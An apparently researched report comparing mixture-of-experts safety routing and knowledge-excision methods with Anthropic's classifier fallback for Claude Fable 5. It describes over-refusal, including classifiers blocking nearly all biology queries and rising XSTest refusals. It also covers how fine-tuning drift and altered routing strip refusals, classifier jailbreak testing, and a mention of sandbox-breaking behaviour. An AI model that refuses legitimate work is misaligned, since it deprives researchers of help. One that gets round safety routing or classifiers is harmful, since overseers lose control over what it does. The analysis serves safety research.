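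So topic and structure together matter more than harmfulness. But the divergence for matched pairs is more than 40% of the divergence for random pairs, so harmfulness, or the vocabulary that comes with it, has some effect. In another test, the router chose more similar experts for a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request than for refusals of two different requests, so a model can evidently refuse or comply using almost the same experts.

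Routing also differs little between harmless and harmful prompts in Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 32 layers of eight experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared how often the router picked each of the 256 experts for the two kinds of prompt. For 216 of them, the average share of a layer's routing differed by less than 0.05, compared with a typical share of 0.125. Of the other 40, the router picked 22 more often for harmless prompts and 18 more often for harmful ones. This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten prompts and Siddiky chose the cutoff after inspecting the scores. The topics of a few prompts could account for many of the 40 differences.

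The evidence for routing by subject is mixed too. *SEUF* (2024) reports that text on a given topic relies on about 6 to 9 of 64 experts, but Wang and colleagues found that experts in a standard model grouped text by features such as prepositions and proper names. These findings are compatible if a router responds largely to vocabulary and grammar, which vary with subject.

A request's wording can affect routing even when its subject and intent stay the same. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired plain harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions that it answered. Some experts were consistently more active on the disguised versions. The sets of these experts for three kinds of disguise overlapped about five times as much as chance would predict.

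A router's untrained preference matters less if a developer can change it through training. REX trained routers to send most biology text to the new experts. *UpSafe℃* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained routers on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and the routers then sent harmful prompts mostly to added safety experts. However, the paper illustrated this with harmful requests and MMLU questions, which differ in subject and format as well as harmfulness. Separating a dangerous virology question from an ordinary one would be a harder test.

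### Two questions about influenza

Suppose one user asks how a flu vaccine trains the immune system, and another asks for help making a flu strain spread more easily.

If the router follows subject alone, it sends both the vaccine question and the dangerous request to the virology experts. The full model can still answer the first and refuse the second, because the tokens' internal representations differ even when the experts are the same. After the developer deletes those experts, the router sends both to the ordinary experts with the next-highest scores. The model probably gives a poorer answer to the vaccine question. It has less knowledge to draw on for the dangerous request, but it may also have lost its tendency to refuse such requests if it learned that tendency in the deleted experts.

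If the router follows harmfulness alone, the vaccine question goes wherever other harmless questions go, and the dangerous one goes to the experts that support refusals. There are then no virology experts to delete, because a paper on viral genetics isn't a harmful request and the model would have learned from it in its ordinary experts. A developer who tracked dangerous virology requests to locate the hazard would find the refusal experts, and deleting them would remove the refusals while the virology knowledge stayed in the model.

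A useful combination needs a router that responds to both. Suppose a layer has a virology expert, a safety expert and two general experts, and runs the two with the highest scores. These scores are invented for illustration:

| Question | Virology | Safety | General A | General B | Experts used, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, full model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Virology 0.73, general A 0.27 |
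| Dangerous, full model | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Virology 0.62, safety 0.38 |
| Vaccine, excised model | – | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | General A 0.73, general B 0.27 |
| Dangerous, excised model | – | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Safety 0.62, general A 0.38 |

In this case, the two kinds of routing work well together. Deleting the virology expert even gives the safety expert more weight on the dangerous question.

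REX could upset this balance, because in two of its three models it pushes the target experts' average share of the routing weight on target text towards at least 0.75. All the other experts, including any that support refusals, would then share 0.25 or less. REX also adds eight target experts to layers that run eight experts per token, so a token could be routed only to target experts. The 0.75 threshold applies to an average over papers and layers, so a particular request might still reach a safety expert. The target experts, the attention mechanism and the always-on block could also learn to refuse. Still, very effective capability routing could leave little room for safety routing in the same layer.

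### Fine-tuning can move harmful requests

Safety functions concentrated in a few experts are fragile, and even innocent changes to a model can disturb them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. If $p_i$ is the original model's routing probability for expert *i* and $q_i$ is the fine-tuned model's, the drift is

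$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is 0 when nothing has changed. The drift grew during training and rose along with the share of unsafe answers, even when the researchers trained only on 5,500 ordinary instructions.

Their method, SafeMoE, penalizes this drift. Before fine-tuning, it records the routing probabilities at the last token of each of 100 harmful instructions. It then pauses the main training at intervals to pull the router back towards those probabilities, which adds about 2% to the training time.

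Fine-tuning OLMoE on dialogue summaries mixed with some harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 0 to 62.0. This score is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe. With the penalty, it rose only to 5.0, and the summarization score was 48.9, compared with 49.3 without the penalty. The penalty was less effective on a second task, writing database queries, where the harmfulness score was still 17.0.

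The small loss of task performance is partly a product of how Kim and colleagues tuned the method. They chose the strongest penalty that kept the loss to about 1%, so the more informative result is how much safety they obtained within that limit. They also tested five larger models after fine-tuning them on harmful examples alone. Each cell gives accuracy on a shortened MMLU, then the harmfulness score:

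| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.4 / 2 | 77.5 / 84 | 79.6 / 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 89.6 / 1 | 89.1 / 67 | 88.8 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 83.3 / 2 | 80.7 / 83 | 81.4 / 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.4 / 7 | 89.5 / 79 | 89.8 / 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.9 / 7 | 66.5 / 78 | 78.4 / 8 |

The penalty barely lowers scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and often raises them. With the penalty, gpt-oss-20b still scores 5.8 points lower than the original model. The shortened test has ten questions per subject, so it couldn't detect a moderate loss in virology or chemistry.

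REX retrains the router and then post-trains the whole model, so it could plausibly cause this kind of drift. For example, if the starting model already refused requests about explosives, moving its biology knowledge into removable experts might weaken those refusals, even though the two subjects have little in common. Jin and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens.

Adding the penalty to REX would conflict with relocation if the developer used the original model's routing as the reference, because the new target experts didn't exist in that model. Suppose relocation gives them a share *s* of the routing probability on dangerous virology requests and shrinks every other expert's share in proportion. The drift is then $-\ln(1-s)$, or 1.2 when *s* is 0.7. The penalty would push those requests back towards the original experts, undoing part of the relocation. A developer could avoid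 this by first relocating the knowledge, then training the model to refuse, and then recording the routing to preserve.

### Refusals that bypass the unsafe experts

Stable routing doesn't guarantee that an expert is safe. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training can succeed by routing harmful requests to other experts, while leaving the experts that produced the harmful answers largely unchanged.

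They tested this by training all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse, then forcing it to use the original model's routing while it read each disguised request. The trained model responded harmlessly 99–100% of the time with its own routing, but only 54–61% of the time with the original routing. The original model's rate was 10–47%, depending on the disguise, so between half and three-quarters of the improvement depended on the new routing.

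Their method, RASA, first finds the experts that disguised requests activate unusually often. It freezes the router and trains only those experts to refuse, then trains the router to treat a disguised request like the plain version. A model trained this way still responded harmlessly 94–96% of the time after its original routing was restored. This is less surprising given that RASA had changed the routing far less, so restoring it disturbed the model less.

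Two other tests give better evidence that RASA changed the experts themselves. When Liang and colleagues returned the repaired experts to their original values, the harmless rate fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's harmless rate from 10% to 74%. The repaired experts made up 10–15% of each layer, so a fairly small part of a model can hold much of its ability to refuse.

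*GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can also redirect questions away from the experts that store the relevant knowledge without erasing it. *SEUF* found that this shift occurs even with a frozen router, because changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next layer's router. Freezing the routers during later safety training therefore doesn't guarantee that the routing will stay the same.

In a model with removable virology experts, a bypass would affect the full and public versions differently. Vetted users of the full model might get worse answers, because the bypass could divert harmless virology questions along with dangerous ones. The virology experts would still contain the hazardous knowledge, so later training that shifted the routing could expose it. In the public model, a bypass could help refusals survive the removal of the virology experts, because the experts that learned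 to refuse would be ordinary ones that the developer keeps.

But a bypass would also weaken REX's main protection, which depends on virology-related text reaching the target experts during post-training. If safety training diverts that text to ordinary experts, those experts may learn virology that excision can't remove.

RASA would repair the virology experts directly, so the model would learn to refuse dangerous virology requests in the same experts that are due for deletion. The model might also start refusing the legitimate questions those experts are meant to help answer. A developer could instead teach refusals with the virology experts switched off, then test the full model. This should leave the public model's refusals intact, though the full model might refuse less reliably.

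Liang and colleagues' experiment also suggests a check on REX. All the original experts remain in the excised model, so a researcher could force it to use the original model's routing on WMDP questions. A large rise in the score would suggest that some of the hazardous knowledge was still in the model and that relocation had only bypassed it.

### Adding safety experts, or spreading safety across more of them

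*MESA*, presented at ICML in 2026, spreads safety duties across more experts so that safety is not concentrated in a few. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one arrangement to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty reflects how much useful ability is at risk when an expert is given a safety duty. MESA then trains the router to use the chosen experts while keeping its overall routing pattern close to the original.

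Spreading safety across more experts should make refusals less sensitive to deleting some of them. If refusals depended equally on all the experts, deleting REX's targets, about 3% of the experts in a Qwen3.5 layer, would remove little of the refusal behavior. But MESA could assign safety duties to the target experts if doing so carried the lowest penalty. A developer combining the methods would need to rule those experts out, for example by making their penalty very high.

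Sun and colleagues add new experts instead. They start from a dense model and find the three layers whose internal activity best separates harmful from harmless prompts. In each, they keep the original feed-forward block as a general expert and add three copies as safety experts. They train the copies on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, then freeze all the experts and train the routers on those requests plus 915 harmless ones. The second stage includes the penalty

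$$-\bigl[h\ln p_{\text{safety}}+(1-h)\ln p_{\text{general}}\bigr]$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and the two probabilities are the router's totals for the safety experts and the general expert.

This penalty would compete with REX's in a shared layer. On a dangerous virology request, it would push the safety experts' share towards 1, while REX's would push the virology experts' share towards 0.75 or more. The obvious solution is to put safety experts in a few layers and removable subject experts in the rest. Some knowledge of the subject would then remain in the layers without removable experts, so the developer would have to check how much hazardous knowledge survived removal.

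The second system named SafeMoE, from *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does nearly the opposite of excision. It keeps hazardous knowledge in the model and uses it to write safe answers that are more informative than a refusal. If a user asks about dumping industrial waste in a river, for example, the model should explain the damage and discourage the act without giving instructions.

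They train up to 18 small add-on experts for Mistral-7B. Each expert is trained only on harmful answers from one category, such as cybercrime or drugs and weapons. They then freeze these experts and train a router on 800 safe, informative answers written by GPT-4. With all 18 experts, the share of responses judged safe rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and the average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10.

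The model's safety depends heavily on the router. When the researchers chose the expert once, based on the last token of the prompt, and kept it for the whole response, the model produced unsafe answers. The design is a poor fit for open-weight release because users can change the routing and the experts were trained to give harmful answers.

Hazardous knowledge can contribute to safe answers, so deleting it might make a model worse at explaining a danger. But Hashemzadeh and colleagues found that the harmful training data was replaceable. Experts trained on 8,000 safe answers produced 84–94% safe responses across four categories, with informativeness scores of about 8. Harmful data mainly reduced the number of safe examples needed, so a developer who deleted hazardous knowledge could still teach the model to give useful safety information by using more safe examples.

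### What the safety methods cost

The general-ability scores for these methods mostly hold up. The more consistent loss is in willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, which XSTest measures:

| Method and model | General ability, before and after | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| RASA, Qwen3-30B-A3B | MMLU 74% → 81%; arithmetic 94% → 92% | 5% → 24% |
| RASA, OLMoE | MMLU 38% → 42%; arithmetic 62% → 71% | 17% → 24% |
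| UpSafe, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three tests 60.4% → 61.0% | 3.6% → 18.0% |
| UpSafe, Llama 3.1-8B | Average of three tests 60.2% → 60.4% | 6.4% → 6.0% |
| UpSafe, Qwen2.5-14B | Average of three tests 65.3% → 64.2% | 3.2% → 9.2% |

The RASA rows show results from training on all three kinds of disguise together. Liang and colleagues don't regard the MMLU gains as real improvements, because RASA adds no general training text. Full-parameter safety training was much worse on XSTest, with refusal rates of 50–97%. UpSafe increased refusals of harmless prompts in five of the six models Sun and colleagues tested. UpSafe has a setting that shifts weight between the general and safety experts after training, so a developer can trade some safety for fewer needless refusals.

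The published summary of MESA describes the impact on mathematics, coding and reasoning as minimal but gives no figures. Hashemzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 37% to 55%, and that the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 4% to 8%. They also mention trade-offs on MMLU and arithmetic but don't quantify them.

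The XSTest results matter for a combined model because legitimate virology questions often sound dangerous. Removing the hazardous-knowledge experts makes the public model less able to answer these questions, and safety routing could also make it refuse them more often. MMLU would measure only the loss of ability. In the full model, over-refusal could keep virologists from getting knowledge that the developer had kept specifically for them.

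### The nearest experiment

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, came closest to testing both kinds of routing in one model. They took a 7-billion-parameter model, trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and combined them with an expert that preserved the original model. They then trained a router on 5% of the instruction data. The scores before and after they added the safety expert were:

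| Skill | Without the safety expert | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74.9 | 94.0 |
| Knowledge | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Mathematics | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Code | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 45.8 | 45.6 |
| Chat | 40.6 | 38.7 |

Safety improved greatly and the other skills barely changed. The chat score fell by 1.9 points in this step, out of a total drop of 10.2 points from the original model, so most of the drop came from adding the other experts.

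However, all five experts ran on every token, so none could displace another. When Morrison and colleagues limited the model to two experts per token, the mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4 and code from 49.9 to 19.3, while safety fell only to 91.9. This is mildly reassuring about refusals, but less reassuring for a virologist who depends on the subject experts. The result may not carry over to models with hundreds of much smaller experts, and the researchers did not include a hazardous subject or delete an expert.

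Their work also suggests a problem for capability routing. FlexOlmo kept the shared layers frozen while training each expert, but Morrison and colleagues found that this did not work well in post-training. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the embeddings and output layer frozen and 46.4 with them trainable, and reinforcement learning required changes to attention as well. Removing an expert leaves these shared parameters in place, so if the post-training examples include virology, some of that knowledge could end up in them, as it could in GRAM's core.

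This evidence suggests that routing for capability and routing for safety are compatible in principle, since a router can respond to subject and harmfulness at once. The greater risk is that training for one will undo the other. A direct test would confine virology knowledge to removable experts, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then compare the model with and without those experts on dangerous and harmless requests, both about virology and about unrelated subjects. Deleting the same number of random experts instead would show whether any change in refusals came specifically from losing the virology experts.

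## Claude Fable 5: sending biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model

Anthropic doesn't use its own removable modules, GRAM, in any Claude model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it left the hazardous knowledge in the model and restricted who could use that knowledge.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products with identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is available only to approved organizations. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check every request to Fable 5. When one detects a restricted subject, such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) writes the answer. This switch, which Anthropic calls a fallback, replaces the whole model rather than individual experts inside it.

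According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice when the model switches, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they switch back. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a virology paper in a folder could trigger a fallback even if the user's question was about something else. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, flagged requests get no answer.

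### Nearly all biology at launch

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become much better at real scientific work. Its example was adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5 outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

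Fable 5 therefore launched with fallbacks on most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, which would have kept the model from everyone, including lawyers and programmers who never ask about biology. Anthropic accepted the false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

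It also argued that a narrower classifier would be hard to build, because harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone working on a weapon could claim to be doing this kind of research.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. That figure averages all users and all restricted subjects, and the rates for biologists are much higher. An Anthropic representative conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned that Fable would send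 biological and chemical research questions to an older model.

### Scores from a mixture of two models

The fallbacks made it hard for outsiders to tell how good Fable was. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testing organizations dealt with this. They had little time, because Anthropic suspended access three days after the launch to comply with a US export control directive, which the government later lifted.

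Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers and 55.56% without them. If Fable correctly answered about 93% of the questions it attempted, it must have refused about 40% of the set. Yet the company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

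The GPQA result is reassuring for users who have the fallback, because Opus 4.8 evidently answered the flagged questions well enough for the combined score to rank second among all the models tested. For a developer who hadn't set up the fallback, the model would have ranked 94th.

Longer tasks were harder to score. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests work over many steps, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the drop from 22.8% to 17.6% doesn't reliably measure how much the fallback lowers performance.

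Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published a score that combined both models' answers. The ARC Prize Foundation initially declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required 30-day retention of users' prompts and the foundation wanted to protect its private questions. Any score measured with the classifiers on is also provisional, since Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time.

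### The narrower rules since August

On 6 August 2026, Anthropic revised its biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and helps doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

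The 85% figure is little evidence of how the classifier affects researchers, because Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier flags something outside its intended scope, and dual-use research is inside that scope. If a scientist asks for help with legitimate vaccine work and Opus 5 answers instead, Anthropic doesn't count that as a false positive. The company also hasn't said what share of the remaining fallbacks are false positives or how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

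Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to Opus 5, but that biology blocks fell by about 40% from Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. If Fable 5.1 blocked 15% as many biology requests as the model did at launch, Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many (0.15 × 0.60). This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different mixes of requests.

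The rules for chemistry are less clear. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects likely to trigger a fallback, and names Opus 5 as the model that handles flagged chemistry. The figures for August and November cover only biology, so a chemist can't tell from them whether Fable now answers ordinary questions about reaction mechanisms, which would probably have triggered a fallback at launch.

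According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology to need classifiers like Fable's, and its flagged requests also go to Opus 5. Opus 5 has narrower safeguards of its own but no fallback model for biology or chemistry. Dual-use biology requests from the public therefore go to Opus 5 whether the user chooses Fable 5 or Opus 5.5.

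### Access for vetted life scientists

At launch, Anthropic planned to give a few researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but that version took some time to arrive. *Claude accelerates protein design*, which Anthropic published after releasing Opus 5, still described life-science research as blocked in the company's most capable model and called an access program one of the company's highest priorities.

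Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September the company had set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants. Approved users get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but the model's other restrictions still apply. The program then accepted only US organizations, and R&D World described it as invitation-only. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic has since expanded the program, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply.

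Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a scientist with full access gets all of the original's knowledge and skill. By contrast, the full models in the experiments with removable parameters were often somewhat worse than ordinary ones. The remaining drawbacks for a vetted scientist are having to apply and wait and, by default, having their data kept for 30 days for safety monitoring.

### How much worse the weaker model's answer is

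Anthropic's tests of Mythos show what the model can do when the safeguards don't intervene, so comparing Mythos with the fallback model gives an estimate of what a redirected request loses. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September ones. In each pair, Mythos comes first and the fallback model second:

| Test | June: Mythos 5 / Opus 4.8 | September: Mythos 5.1 / Opus 5 |
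|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry (harder version in September) | 90.1 / 86.2 | 69.2 / 65.7 |
| Finding function from a molecule's structure | 87.2 / 79.0 | – |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 44.8 / 39.6 | 49.3 / 47.7 |
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 / 59.6 | 70.2 / 61.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | – | 77.2 / 80.0 |
| Designing protein sequences | – | 46.0 / 42.4 |
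| Data puzzles that human experts couldn't solve | – | 44.1 / 51.8 |

In June, a redirected request could get a considerably less accurate answer. Opus 4.8 made about 40% more mistakes than Mythos 5 in organic chemistry (13.8% against 9.9%) and about 64% more in structural biology. By September the gap had narrowed because Opus 5 had become the fallback. Mythos 5.1 led Opus 5 on seven of the ten life-science scores Anthropic published for both models, but its average lead across all ten was only 1.4 points. The single chemistry test suggests a loss of 3.5 points.

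Answers to health questions seem to lose even less quality. On HealthBench, which grades conversations with patients, Opus 5 scored 67.1% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 66.7%. So wrongly flagging a question about symptoms probably makes little difference to the answer.

If Opus 5 is nearly as good as Fable 5, as these small gaps suggest, redirecting requests to it hinders attackers as little as it hinders scientists. Anthropic responds that Opus 5 falls short on long, real-world tasks that lead to new discoveries, and that these tasks carry the significant risk. Short tests would miss most of that difference.

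There is some evidence for this in Terminal-Bench-Science, which measures how well models carry out extended scientific work on a computer. In Anthropic's tests the successive versions of Fable, with safeguards on, scored as follows:

| Model | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |

In August, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored within the margin of error of each other, so this test would have shown no loss from a fallback. Since then, Fable's score has tripled while the fallback model has stayed the same. A researcher whose request goes to Opus 5 is now much further behind the best available model than the September life-science tests suggest. The test covers scientific research in general, so the size of the gap in biology is uncertain.

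The safeguards barely affect the average score. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a score of 75.3% for Mythos on the same test, 0.7 points above Fable 5.2. A difference that small could be noise, or could mean that few of the tasks triggered a fallback. For designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, the same page lists scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, but none for Opus 5, the model the public would get for such a task.

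### The loss beside that of excision

The average loss to someone who uses Fable with the fallback on is roughly

$$\text{loss}=q\,(s_{\text{Fable}}-s_{\text{Opus}})$$

where *q* is the share of the person's requests that the classifier flags and the two scores are what each model would achieve on those requests. Suppose the gap is 9 points, as it was for fixing laboratory protocols. A lawyer with *q* close to 0 loses nothing. A general biologist with a tenth of requests flagged loses 0.9 points on average, and a virologist with nearly all of them flagged loses about 9.

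Unlike redirection, excision weakens answers even to questions that no classifier would flag, such as a doctor's question about anatomy. After the removal of biology and further training, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 14.1 points lower than the original on biology and health subjects, and 2.0 points lower on everything else. The numbers for the two methods come from different models and tests, so comparing them wouldn't tell us which method loses more in total, but redirection does less harm to people doing harmless work in related fields.

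Redirection is also easier to correct. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% within two months of launch without retraining Fable. A developer who discovered that excision had damaged a model's knowledge of immunology would have to restore some of the removed parameters or retrain the model, and couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

Users of Fable at least know when they are getting the weaker model. A model that lacks the knowledge may give no sign that it does. For instance, Rathi and Radford's filtered models often made up answers to medical questions.

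However, redirection relies on a classifier that can fail, and if someone gets a dangerous request past it, Fable answers with its full knowledge. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model respond as if the safeguards weren't there. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it's probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker first. An attacker who gets past an excised model's refusals gains much less, if the removal was thorough.

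### The argument over how much loss is acceptable

Anthropic justifies the loss by the size of the possible harm. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It had earlier called the same judgment about Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

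Outsiders can't easily check these claims. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence and that the company has disclosed no third-party evaluation of it. The critique calls for independent verification. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports some skepticism about Anthropic's claim that it found cases in which its systems could have been used towards biological weapons.

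These doubts could support either looser or stricter rules. If Anthropic overestimates the danger, biologists have gone without a valuable tool for little benefit, but if it underestimates the danger, the changes in August and November may have loosened the rules too much.

The restrictions mostly hurt the people who could do the most good with the model. Anthropic says it sees AI's greatest opportunity in biology and medicine, the subjects it restricted most heavily. Patients could also lose if the restrictions slow research. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company is always balancing faster development of medicines against the need to limit risk.

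Anthropic's own scientists have had access to the unrestricted model. The company reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its internal drug-design work about tenfold, and in June it announced plans to run its own drug programs. It says these will focus on areas that drug companies find financially unattractive, but it still has an advantage over the outside laboratories it restricts. Anthropic also charges users for requests that a biology classifier stops before any answer begins, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says that charging for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

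Vetted access is Anthropic's main answer to the complaint about researchers, and it works well for those who get it because it restores nearly everything. It works less well for people without an established institution. A program built around verified organizations is easier for a drug company to join than for a student or a small laboratory abroad, even if their work is equally legitimate.

This approach doesn't work once the weights are public, because users can then run the model without the classifier. The loss of capability has to be built into the model itself, so it also affects people whose requests would never have triggered a fallback.
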